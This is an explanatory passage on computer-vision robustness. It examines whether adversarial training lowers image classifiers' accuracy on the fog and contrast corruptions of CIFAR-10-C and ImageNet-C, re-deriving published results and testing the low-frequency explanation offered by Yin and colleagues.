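# Does adversarial training still hurt accuracy on fog and low contrast in large vision models?

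## What are fog and contrast corruptions, and what is adversarial training?

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Small changes to a picture can make them fail where a person would not. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute a change that is too faint to notice but produces a wrong answer. Ordinary damage such as fog, blur, sensor noise or poor light also causes errors. Researchers call this damage a common corruption when a fixed program imitates it on test images.

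Adversarial training, the standard defence against deliberate attacks, means training the network on attacked images. It also affects accuracy on images with ordinary damage. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) reported that it improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and low contrast. They proposed an explanation based on how coarse or fine each corruption is. Their networks were convolutional and, by today's standards, small. Large vision models now often have a different architecture and are trained on far more images, with much heavier alterations. Does adversarial training still reduce their accuracy on fog and low contrast?

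### The two test sets

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10-C starts from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images only 32 pixels wide. Both benchmarks corrupt every image in about 15 ways, at five severities each, so a full ImageNet-C test uses 75 corrupted copies of the validation set.

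The corruptions come in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). They asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

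Papers that report results on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C may use different corruptions or somewhat different images. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues reported results for speckle noise and Gaussian blur but not for Gaussian noise or frost, and on ImageNet they could run only 12 of the 15 corruptions. They also computed the ImageNet corruptions in memory, whereas the official images are lightly compressed JPEG files. The benchmark's README, which survives in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommends using the saved files so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

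Severity also matters. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, excludes severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) uses severity 3 as a realistic but still challenging level. An average over all five severities mixes images that people recognize at a glance with some they might well get wrong.

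### Mean corruption error

The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_f(c,s)$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet (written $A$), a convolutional network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{E_f(c,1)+\dots+E_f(c,5)}{E_A(c,1)+\dots+E_A(c,5)},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_f(c).$$

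The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. Papers usually report the result as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a convolutional network and the standard baseline on ImageNet, has an mCE of 76.7, with 66 on fog, 71 on contrast and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

A model's mCE can be a misleading guide to how it performs on fog. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network in the same comparison, has an mCE of 104.4, which is worse than AlexNet's. But it scores 97 on fog and 98 on contrast, slightly better than AlexNet on both. Much of the increase in its average comes from JPEG compression, where it scores 134.

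Researchers can also choose the baseline. When Yin and colleagues compute mCE on CIFAR-10-C, they divide by the errors of their own standard model, which was trained without adversarial examples. A score of 100 then means as many errors as that model makes, a far more demanding level than AlexNet's.

### What the program does to the pixels

Contrast is the simpler of the two corruptions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the program takes the mean $\mu$ of each colour channel over the whole image and pulls every pixel towards it:

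$$x' = c\,(x-\mu)+\mu .$$

A factor $c$ of 1 would leave the image unchanged, and 0 would turn it into a flat patch of colour. Every factor in the benchmark is below 1, so the test covers only washed-out images, although real photographs can also have too much contrast. At the strongest ImageNet setting, $c=0.05$, two pixels that were 200 brightness levels apart end up 10 apart. When the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format, the 256 possible levels of each channel shrink to about 13, and some fine differences are permanently lost.

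Fog takes two steps. The program first draws a cloudy pattern $P$, with values from 0 to 1, by the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics for making random landscapes. It starts from widely spaced points, sets the point between them to their average plus a random offset, then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller offsets until it has filled every pixel. A decay parameter $d$ governs how fast the offsets shrink (by a factor of $d^2$ at each halving), so a low $d$ gives rougher fog. The program then adds the pattern with strength $a$ and rescales the sum, where $m$ is the largest pixel value in the original image:

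$$x' = (x+aP)\,\frac{m}{m+a}.$$

Every image gets its own cloud, which is grey because the same pattern goes into all three colour channels. The settings below come from the Python library yamle's adaptation of the benchmark's released code. The "image kept" columns apply the formula to an image whose brightest pixel is 1.

| Severity | Contrast $c$, ImageNet-C | Contrast $c$, CIFAR-10-C | Fog $(a, d)$, ImageNet-C | Image kept | Fog $(a, d)$, CIFAR-10-C | Image kept |
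|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | (1.5, 2) | 0.40 | (0.2, 3) | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (2, 2) | 0.33 | (0.5, 3) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | (2.5, 1.7) | 0.29 | (0.75, 2.5) | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.29 | (1, 2) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | (3, 1.4) | 0.25 | (1.5, 1.75) | 0.40 |

Fog includes a contrast reduction. At severity 1 on ImageNet-C, it multiplies the photograph by 0.4, exactly as the contrast corruption does, and then adds a cloud over the result, so a model's results on the two corruptions are probably related. The same severity number means different strengths on different test sets. The mildest contrast setting on ImageNet-C equals severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C, and the strongest CIFAR-10-C fog is about as thick as the weakest ImageNet-C fog, so a loss in percentage points on one set is a poor guide to the loss on the other.

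### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the network $f_\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is over the changes $\delta$ an adversary could make to the image, and it picks out the one that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single pixel value can change. Under the $L_2$ norm,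 it is the maximum Euclidean length of the whole change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. That budget, written 8/255, became customary on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) also uses 4/255, with two steps of a refined version of the same attack.

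Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on undamaged images. The wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training. Their adversarially trained network reaches 87.3% on clean images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step attack (its robust accuracy).

Fog and contrast corruptions change pixels by far more than the adversary's budget allows. If a pixel is 100 levels brighter than its channel's mean, the mildest contrast corruption in ImageNet-C moves it by 60 levels, while the adversary in training could move it by at most 4. Any effect of adversarial training on fog accuracy is therefore a side effect, which the training objective neither guarantees nor rules out. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly distinguish corruption robustness, which they define as average performance over a set of corruptions, from adversarial robustness,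 which they define as performance under the worst small change.

Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks became robust only by losing accuracy on clean images, and some ended up giving the same answer for every image. Larger networks fitted the attacked images better. This gives some reason to hope that the side effects of adversarial training shrink in large models, though the experiments did not test corruptions like fog.

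### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency is the number of times an image alternates between light and dark across a given width. In a photo of a zebra under an evening sky, the sky brightens gradually towards the horizon, over hundreds of pixels, so it is mostly low frequency. The stripes switch between black and white every few pixels, so they contain high frequencies, as do the blades of grass and the sharp outline of the animal.

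The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. A wave's energy, or power, is its strength squared, and the image's power spectrum is a map of power against frequency.

Everyday photographs have similar spectra. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports that the power in randomly chosen patches of natural scenes falls roughly as one over the square of the frequency, so a wave with twice the frequency has, on average, about a quarter of the power. The exponent varies between pictures. *Nature in motion* gives a typical range of 0.8 to 1.6 for the slope of the amplitude (the square root of power), which means 1.6 to 3.2 for power. Power falls with frequency mainly because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface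 and have similar brightness, with abrupt changes only at edges and in texture. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) recounts a fuller explanation, in which a natural image is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

This is why "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" are relative terms when Yin and colleagues apply them to corruptions. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, but it counts as high-frequency because it has much more energy at high frequencies than a photograph does. Lowering contrast changes the image by $-(1-c)(x-\mu)$, which is a faded negative of the photograph, so the energy of the change is mostly at low frequencies, as it is in the photograph. Fog is smoother still. Even at its roughest setting, $d=1.4$, the random offsets shrink by nearly half each time the spacing halves, and most of the cloud consists of broad light and dark areas.

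### Vision transformers and large models

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image, so their early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, drops most of this built-in structure, so it has to learn from data how the parts of an image relate in space. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention. Each of these layers can combine information from any of the patches, using weights that the network computes from the patches themselves.

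As a result, it needs a lot of training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, compared with roughly 25 million for a ResNet-50. They pretrained on 1.3 million images (ImageNet), 14 million (ImageNet-21k) or 303 million (Google's in-house JFT dataset) before adapting the models to particular tasks. With ImageNet alone, the 307-million-parameter model did worse than the 86-million one, and the full benefit of larger models appeared only with JFT.

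Heavy augmentation, which alters the training images strongly and at random, can partly substitute for more images. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that augmentation and regularization, together with more computation, could match the effect of about ten times as much training data. "Large" can refer to the number of parameters, the number of pretraining images or both, and large models are often trained with heavy augmentation too. If a comparison changes all of these at once, we cannot tell which of them affected accuracy on fog.

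### Measuring the loss

Many large models now have published robustness scores. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, models pretrained on large datasets and adversarially trained models. It summarizes ImageNet-C results as mCE, an average over 15 corruptions, so a loss on just two of them can't be identified from the score. To answer the question, we need separate results for fog and contrast, ideally from an adversarially trained model and a standard model of the same kind.

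The fog and contrast penalty is the accuracy that the adversarially trained model loses on these corruptions compared with the standard one. Part of it may reflect a weaker classifier overall. If a model scores 8 points lower than its standard counterpart on clean images and 20 points lower on fog, its fog penalty is 20 points. Subtracting the loss of clean accuracy leaves an excess loss of 12 points. This subtraction is crude, because a one-point difference near 95% accuracy may not mean the same as one near 50%, but it helps separate a general decline from a particular weakness to fog.

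## How much accuracy did adversarial training cost on fog and contrast in the first experiments?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) first came across the fog and contrast losses while studying why a tiny worst-case change can make an image classifier fail. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that such a change leads to the nearest of the many errors the classifier already makes on noisy images. If so, a training method that pushes the nearest errors away should also help with noise, so they tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. It did far better than a standard model on noise. But on the strongest contrast corruption it scored 55.29%, against 85.66% for the standard model, and on the strongest fog it scored 44.17%, against 76.58%.

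These figures became the standard illustration of the problem. Yin and colleagues cite the contrast figures to introduce the puzzle their paper tries to explain. Gilmer, a co-author of both papers, gives a drop from 77% to 44% as a motivating example in the talk *The Robustness Problem*, which matches the fog figures. Both examples come from severity 5, where the loss is largest, and the results at milder severities are quite different.

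### Why adversarial training should help with noise

The argument begins with a linear classifier, which separates two categories by a flat boundary. Take an image $x_0$ that the classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from $x_0$ to the nearest error is then

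$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies about $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$ away from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that. An adversary who knows the right direction therefore needs only a very small change, even though random noise has to be large to cause a mistake once in a hundred tries.

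Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this formula. The formula also implies that if training moves the nearest error further away, the error rate in noise should fall. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related limit for any classifier. When the error rate $\mu$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, so a classifier that makes many errors on noisy images can't be very robust around them.

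None of this covers fog, which is not Gaussian noise. Even for Gaussian noise, adversarial training does not always help in practice. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. That network had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

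### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

For CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues used another network released by Mądry and colleagues, trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the usual limit. They compared it with a standard Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. Yin and colleagues later published the same comparison, using their own Wide ResNet-28-10 as the standard model.

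The scores of the adversarially trained network in the two papers agree to within a tenth of a point on all 15 corruptions, and its clean accuracy of 87.25% fits the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported. Almost certainly it is the same network both times. The two papers therefore amount to one test of one adversarially trained network at one budget, set against two different standard models. (*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) later tried much smaller budgets.)

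The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. The changes come from the figures before rounding, where the papers print them.

| Corruption | Adversarially trained | Standard, Ford and colleagues | Change | Standard, Yin and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 80.2 | 51.1 | +29.1 | 56.8 | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 82.8 | 59.3 | +23.5 | 67.7 | +15.0 |
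| Speckle noise | 81.8 | 62.8 | +19.0 | 70.4 | +11.4 |
| Impulse noise | 68.8 | 53.3 | +15.5 | 54.3 | +14.5 |
| Pixelation | 85.3 | 74.0 | +11.3 | 73.2 | +12.1 |
| JPEG compression | 85.4 | 77.2 | +8.2 | 80.1 | +5.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 82.1 | 75.3 | +6.8 | 72.7 | +9.4 |
| Zoom blur | 82.8 | 79.9 | +2.9 | 80.5 | +2.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.5 | 81.2 | −0.7 | 80.8 | −0.3 |
| Snow | 82.6 | 83.3 | −0.7 | 85.1 | −2.5 |
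| Defocus blur | 83.5 | 85.5 | −2.0 | 84.6 | −1.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 81.8 | 84.8 | −3.0 | 86.0 | −4.2 |
| Brightness | 87.1 | 94.0 | −6.9 | 94.9 | −7.9 |
| Contrast | 77.0 | 92.2 | −15.2 | 82.3 | −5.3 |
| Fog | 72.6 | 90.4 | −17.8 | 90.0 | −17.3 |
| Average | 80.9 | 76.3 | +4.6 | 77.3 | +3.7 |

The gains on noise are large whichever standard model we use as the baseline. The gains on blur are less consistent than summaries of these papers usually suggest. Most of them come from frosted glass blur. On motion and defocus blur, the adversarially trained network is slightly worse than the standard ones. Ford and colleagues write that adversarial training is better on all the blurs, but they are comparing it with training on random noise.

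Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the averaging method. It raises plain average accuracy by about four points, but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 108, worse than the 100 of the baseline, Yin and colleagues' standard model. mCE divides the error on each corruption by the baseline's error, so a couple of corruptions on which the baseline was very accurate can produce a poor score. On brightness, the error rises from 5.1% to 13.0%, for a score of about 255, and on fog it rises from 10.0% to 27.4%, for about 273. Without those two corruptions, the average over the other 13 would be about 84, better than the baseline.

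### How much of the loss is specific to fog and contrast?

The excess loss is the penalty minus the loss of clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues report clean accuracies of 96.26% for their standard model and 87.25% for the adversarially trained one, a difference of 9.0 points. Ford and colleagues report 95% for their standard model, which would make the difference closer to 8. The next table uses 9.0, which is more cautious because using 8 would make every excess loss a point higher.

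For contrast at severity 5, the penalty is 85.66 − 55.29 = 30.4 points, and the excess loss is 30.4 − 9.0 = 21.4 points. The same steps with Ford and colleagues' other results give:

| Corruption and severity | Standard | Adversarially trained | Penalty | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1 | 94.73 | 86.65 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Contrast 2 | 94.22 | 84.59 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Contrast 3 | 93.67 | 82.09 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
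| Contrast 4 | 92.51 | 76.40 | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Contrast 5 | 85.66 | 55.29 | 30.4 | 21.4 |
| Fog 1 | 94.90 | 86.75 | 8.2 | −0.9 |
| Fog 2 | 94.75 | 84.65 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Fog 3 | 93.98 | 79.16 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| Fog 4 | 91.69 | 68.41 | 23.3 | 14.3 |
| Fog 5 | 76.58 | 44.17 | 32.4 | 23.4 |

In fog at severity 1, the adversarially trained network trails the standard model by about as much as it does on clear images, so its lower accuracy on clear images accounts for the gap. The gap then widens because the standard model loses little accuracy under moderate corruption. Between severities 1 and 4 of contrast, the standard model loses about 2 points, while the adversarially trained network loses 10.

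These gaps are too large to be explained by the random choice of test images, because each accuracy is measured on 10,000 images and has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, since each row compares only two trained networks.

For fog, at least, we can repeat the comparison with a different standard model. Yin and colleagues report that their standard model's accuracy on fog was 96.06, 94.84, 93.95, 90.72 and 74.29% at severities 1 to 5. The same adversarially trained network scored 9.3, 10.2, 14.8, 22.3 and 30.1 points lower. After subtracting the clean loss, the excess grows from 0.3 points at severity 1 to 21.1 at severity 5, so the fog result holds with this model too.

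In Ford and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the brightness corruption by 7 to 8 points. This was the third-largest loss, after fog and contrast, but it was no larger than the loss on clean images. Of the 15 corruptions, only fog had a larger loss than clean images with both standard models, and contrast did with one.

Comparing ratios of error rates, instead of subtracting percentage points, is another way to make this adjustment, and it makes adversarial training look less harmful. On clean images the adversarially trained network makes 3.4 times as many errors as Yin and colleagues' standard model (12.75% against 3.74%). On fog at severities 1 to 4 it makes between 3.0 and 3.4 times as many. At severity 5 the ratio is only 2.2, though it would have stayed below 3.9 even if the network had got every image wrong. By this measure, fog multiplies both networks'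 errors by about the same factor, so adversarial training does no particular harm on fog. It just doesn't help there as it does on noise, where the network makes fewer errors than the standard model despite making more on clean images.

The drop in percentage points matters more to someone who has to use the classifier in fog, because a 30-point drop means 30 more wrong answers per hundred images. But the ratio is a reason not to conclude that adversarial training caused the whole excess loss of accuracy by damaging some special ability of the network to recognize objects in fog.

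### The contrast result depends on the standard model

On contrast, the conclusion depends on the choice of standard model. Averaged over the severities, Ford and colleagues' standard model scores 92.2% and Yin and colleagues' scores 82.25%, although both standard models are labelled Wide ResNet-28-10. The adversarially trained network scores 77.0% in both papers, so the penalty is 15.2 points in the first comparison and 5.3 in the second. The network loses 9.0 points on clean images, so on Yin and colleagues' numbers adversarial training has no excess loss on contrast (the figure is about −3.8 points).

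The test images are unlikely to explain the difference on contrast, because the adversarially trained network gets the same contrast score in both papers. The difference must come from the standard models, and neither paper comments on it. On fog, the two standard models score almost the same, 90.4% and 90.0%.

Yin and colleagues do not break down their contrast result by severity, but a rough estimate is possible. If their standard model matched the other one at severities 1 to 4, it would have to score about 36% at severity 5 to average 82.25%. That is well below the adversarially trained network's 55.3%. The real shortfall is probably spread over more than one severity. Still, with a different standard model of the same design, the famous drop from 85.66% to 55.29% might have been much smaller, or even a gain.

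The original finding is therefore better supported for fog than for contrast. A contrast penalty measured on a single pair of networks, in these papers or later ones, deserves some suspicion unless the researchers trained the standard model several times.

### On ImageNet they tested noise training instead

Neither paper tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues explain that nobody had released a robust one, and that the models available from earlier work barely resisted their attacks. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results cover a standard ResNet-50, one trained on noisy images, two with frequency filters on the input, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

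The earlier work showed that adversarial training hurt accuracy on fog and contrast in CIFAR-10-C, but it did not evaluate adversarially robust classifiers on ImageNet, as Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) state in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Yin and colleagues' introduction nevertheless describes the earlier work as showing that noise training and adversarial training both hurt accuracy on fog and contrast in both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

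The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title by Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019), doesn't include such a result either. In it, they recommend that defence designers measure the error rate on noisy images, whereas in the preprint's abstract they had recommended corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. As they warn in the preprint, a test on noise alone would miss the fog problem.

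The ImageNet evidence is about Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images instead of searching for the worst change, as adversarial training does. For each image, the program draws the noise's standard deviation from between zero and a fixed maximum. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that maximum was 0.4 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 0.1, and Ford and colleagues tried both 0.1 and 0.4.

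On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training and noise augmentation produce similar patterns of damage but in different amounts. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, noise augmentation with a maximum of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on clean images, 18.0 on fog and 25.2 on contrast. This is stronger evidence of a particular weakness on fog and contrast than the adversarial results provide, because the errors there also grow more in proportion, by a factor of 2.8 on fog and 2.4 on contrast, compared with 1.7 on clean images. At contrast severity 5, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network scores 19.4%, far below the adversarially trained network.

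The ImageNet results show the same pattern. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 gained 24.6 points on Gaussian noise but lost 2.0 on clean images, 9.8 on fog and 8.7 on contrast. Ford and colleagues used Inception v3, another convolutional network, and found losses of 1.7 points on clean images, 6.0 on fog and 6.2 on contrast.

The noise-training result is only partial evidence about adversarial training on ImageNet. It shows that one form of training against small pixel changes can hurt accuracy on fog and contrast in full-sized photographs, but it doesn't show how much accuracy another form would lose. The details of noise training also matter a great deal. Rusak and colleagues got much better results from it by tuning the noise strength, starting from a pretrained network and leaving half of each training batch clean.

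They also looked at another group's adversarially trained ImageNet network. It was slightly less accurate than a standard network on elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and much less accurate on other corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training had raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points on JPEG compression and by about 4 points on the average corruption. These gains did not carry over from small images to large ones, so there is little reason to assume that the fog loss would stay the same size.

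### JPEG files can hide the loss

The researchers measured the ImageNet losses above on images corrupted in memory, not on the official JPEG files. The compression in those files is hard to see, but Ford and colleagues found that it greatly changes the results. On the strongest Gaussian noise, their noise-trained Inception v3 scored 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the official files.

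They also ran fog and contrast both ways. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when noise augmentation replaces standard training:

| Severity | Contrast, in memory | Contrast, JPEG files | Fog, in memory | Fog, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −2.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −2.8 | +1.7 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | −6.3 | +0.4 | −5.8 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −13.4 | −3.1 | −6.8 | −0.7 |
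| 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | −11.4 | −2.5 |
| Average | −6.2 | −0.2 | −5.9 | −0.1 |

On the official files, the average loss all but disappears. At severities 1 and 2 it turns into a small gain, and only at severities 4 and 5 does the noise-trained network still do worse. (The contrast loss in memory shrinks again at severity 5 because the standard model itself is down to 9.7% there and has little left to lose.)

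Compression lowers the accuracy of both networks, but it lowers the standard network's more. At contrast severity 1, the standard network drops from 68.2% to 62.5% and the noise-trained network from 66.5% to 63.9%. This fits their results on the benchmark's separate JPEG corruption, where the noise-trained network leads by 63.6% to 56.2% when the images are corrupted in memory. An official fog image has two corruptions, fog and compression. Noise training makes a network worse at handling fog but better at handling compression, and the two effects nearly cancel.

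The CIFAR-10-C results don't have this problem, because that test set stores its images as uncompressed arrays. On ImageNet-C, the problem makes later papers harder to compare. If a paper tests an adversarially trained model on the official files and finds only a small fog penalty, the model's tolerance of compression may be hiding part of the loss. This is plausible because adversarial training improved accuracy on JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak and colleagues saw a slight decline on ImageNet, so it is unclear how strong the masking would be there. None of these first papers tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network on fog both with and without compression, which would settle the question.

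*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) scored its ImageNet models on both versions of each corruption, the one applied in memory and the one in the official files. Without both scores, a standard model from one paper can't safely serve as the baseline for an adversarially trained model from another. Ford and colleagues' standard Inception v3 averages 59.9% on fog in memory and 52.4% on the official files. That 7.5-point difference, for the same network, is larger than the 5.9-point fog penalty they were measuring.

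## Why would adversarial training hurt low-frequency corruptions?

Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely on the broad light and dark areas of an image (its low frequencies) and ignore fine detail. This helps when noise has ruined the detail but hurts when fog or low contrast has altered the broad areas. The explanation holds only if fog and low contrast mainly alter low frequencies, adversarial training makes the network depend more on those frequencies, and that dependence causes the loss of accuracy. The evidence for the last condition is much weaker than for the other two.

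Adversarial training might hurt accuracy on fog and low contrast because it favors networks that rely on low frequencies, which these corruptions alter. An adversary with a fixed perturbation budget can cancel the weak high-frequency components of a photograph but can only partly reduce the strong low-frequency ones.

The frequencies of adversarial attacks fit this explanation. Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against a standard network and an adversarially trained one, then computed the spectra of the image changes that fooled each. The changes that fooled the standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they had relatively more fine detail than photographs do. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like photographs. The attack changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the spectrum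 of the changes roughly shows which frequencies the network is sensitive to.

### Spectra and heat maps

To measure the spectra of the corruptions, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version at severity 3 and averaged the strength of each frequency across these differences. The results confirmed that noise is a high-frequency corruption and that fog and contrast are low-frequency ones, which is hardly disputed.

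They then used Fourier heat maps to find out which frequencies upset each network. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pattern with a single wave, whose spacing and direction depend on the position $(i,j)$ in the map, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. The test adds this pattern to an image $X$ with a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},\qquad r\in\{-1,1\}.$$

The colour of each point on the map shows the network's error rate on images with one particular wave added. The lowest frequencies are at the centre.

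On CIFAR-10, they used $v=4$ and 1,000 test images. Spread over the 1,024 pixels of a colour channel, this typically changes each pixel by about 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the adversary's per-pixel limit in training. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Compared with the standard network, the adversarially trained one was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where they had a noise-trained network but no adversarially trained one.

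Yin and colleagues also tested random noise from bands of frequencies in place of single waves. They filtered Gaussian noise and rescaled it to an L2 norm of 8 in each channel, so that every band had the same total energy. The narrowest low-frequency band held only the average brightness and waves that complete at most one cycle across the image. On noise from this band, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network. On high-frequency noise, it did far worse than both.

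Adversarial training creates a weakness at low frequencies, at least in this network, though the clearest evidence comes from a very narrow band. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that Yin and colleagues had not justified their choices of strength and bandwidth. The reviewer also asked why Fourier analysis was the right tool, since it is usually used to study linear systems that behave the same way everywhere.

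### Putting a filter in front of the network

Heat maps show what a network is sensitive to, but not whether that sensitivity causes the loss of accuracy on fog. Changing the frequencies a network can use helps test this. Yin and colleagues trained some networks with a low-pass filter on the input, which removes fine detail, and others with a high-pass filter, which removes the coarsest variation. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for the corruptions averaged over the five severities.

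| Test | Standard | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet-C, fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-C, shot noise | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |

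As predicted, the low-pass filter improves accuracy on noise and lowers it on fog and contrast on both datasets. The drop on fog and contrast is much larger than the drop on clean images. These networks were trained without adversarial examples, so removing fine detail is enough to produce a pattern like the one in adversarial training.

The high-pass results differ between the datasets. On ImageNet, the filter raises fog accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% and contrast accuracy by 4.6 points, although it slightly lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C it lowers accuracy on both corruptions, just by less than it lowers accuracy on noise. (In their main text, Yin and colleagues write that the high-pass filter hurts on every corruption, which is true only of the CIFAR-10-C results.)

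The ImageNet gain is the paper's best evidence that dependence on low frequencies is what hurts accuracy in fog. But the filter is very light. If we take the paper's definition literally, the filter removes 447 of the 50,176 frequency components in each channel: the average brightness, and the waves whose stripes run exactly horizontally or vertically. Fog raises the average brightness of most images, so discarding the average might account for much of the benefit. Removing the average also turns a contrast reduction into a plain rescaling of the image, which may be easier for a network to handle. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from a general preference for fine detail.

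### Accuracy against high-frequency energy

Yin and colleagues also looked for a relationship across all the corruptions at once. For a corruption $C$, they computed the share of its energy at high frequencies,

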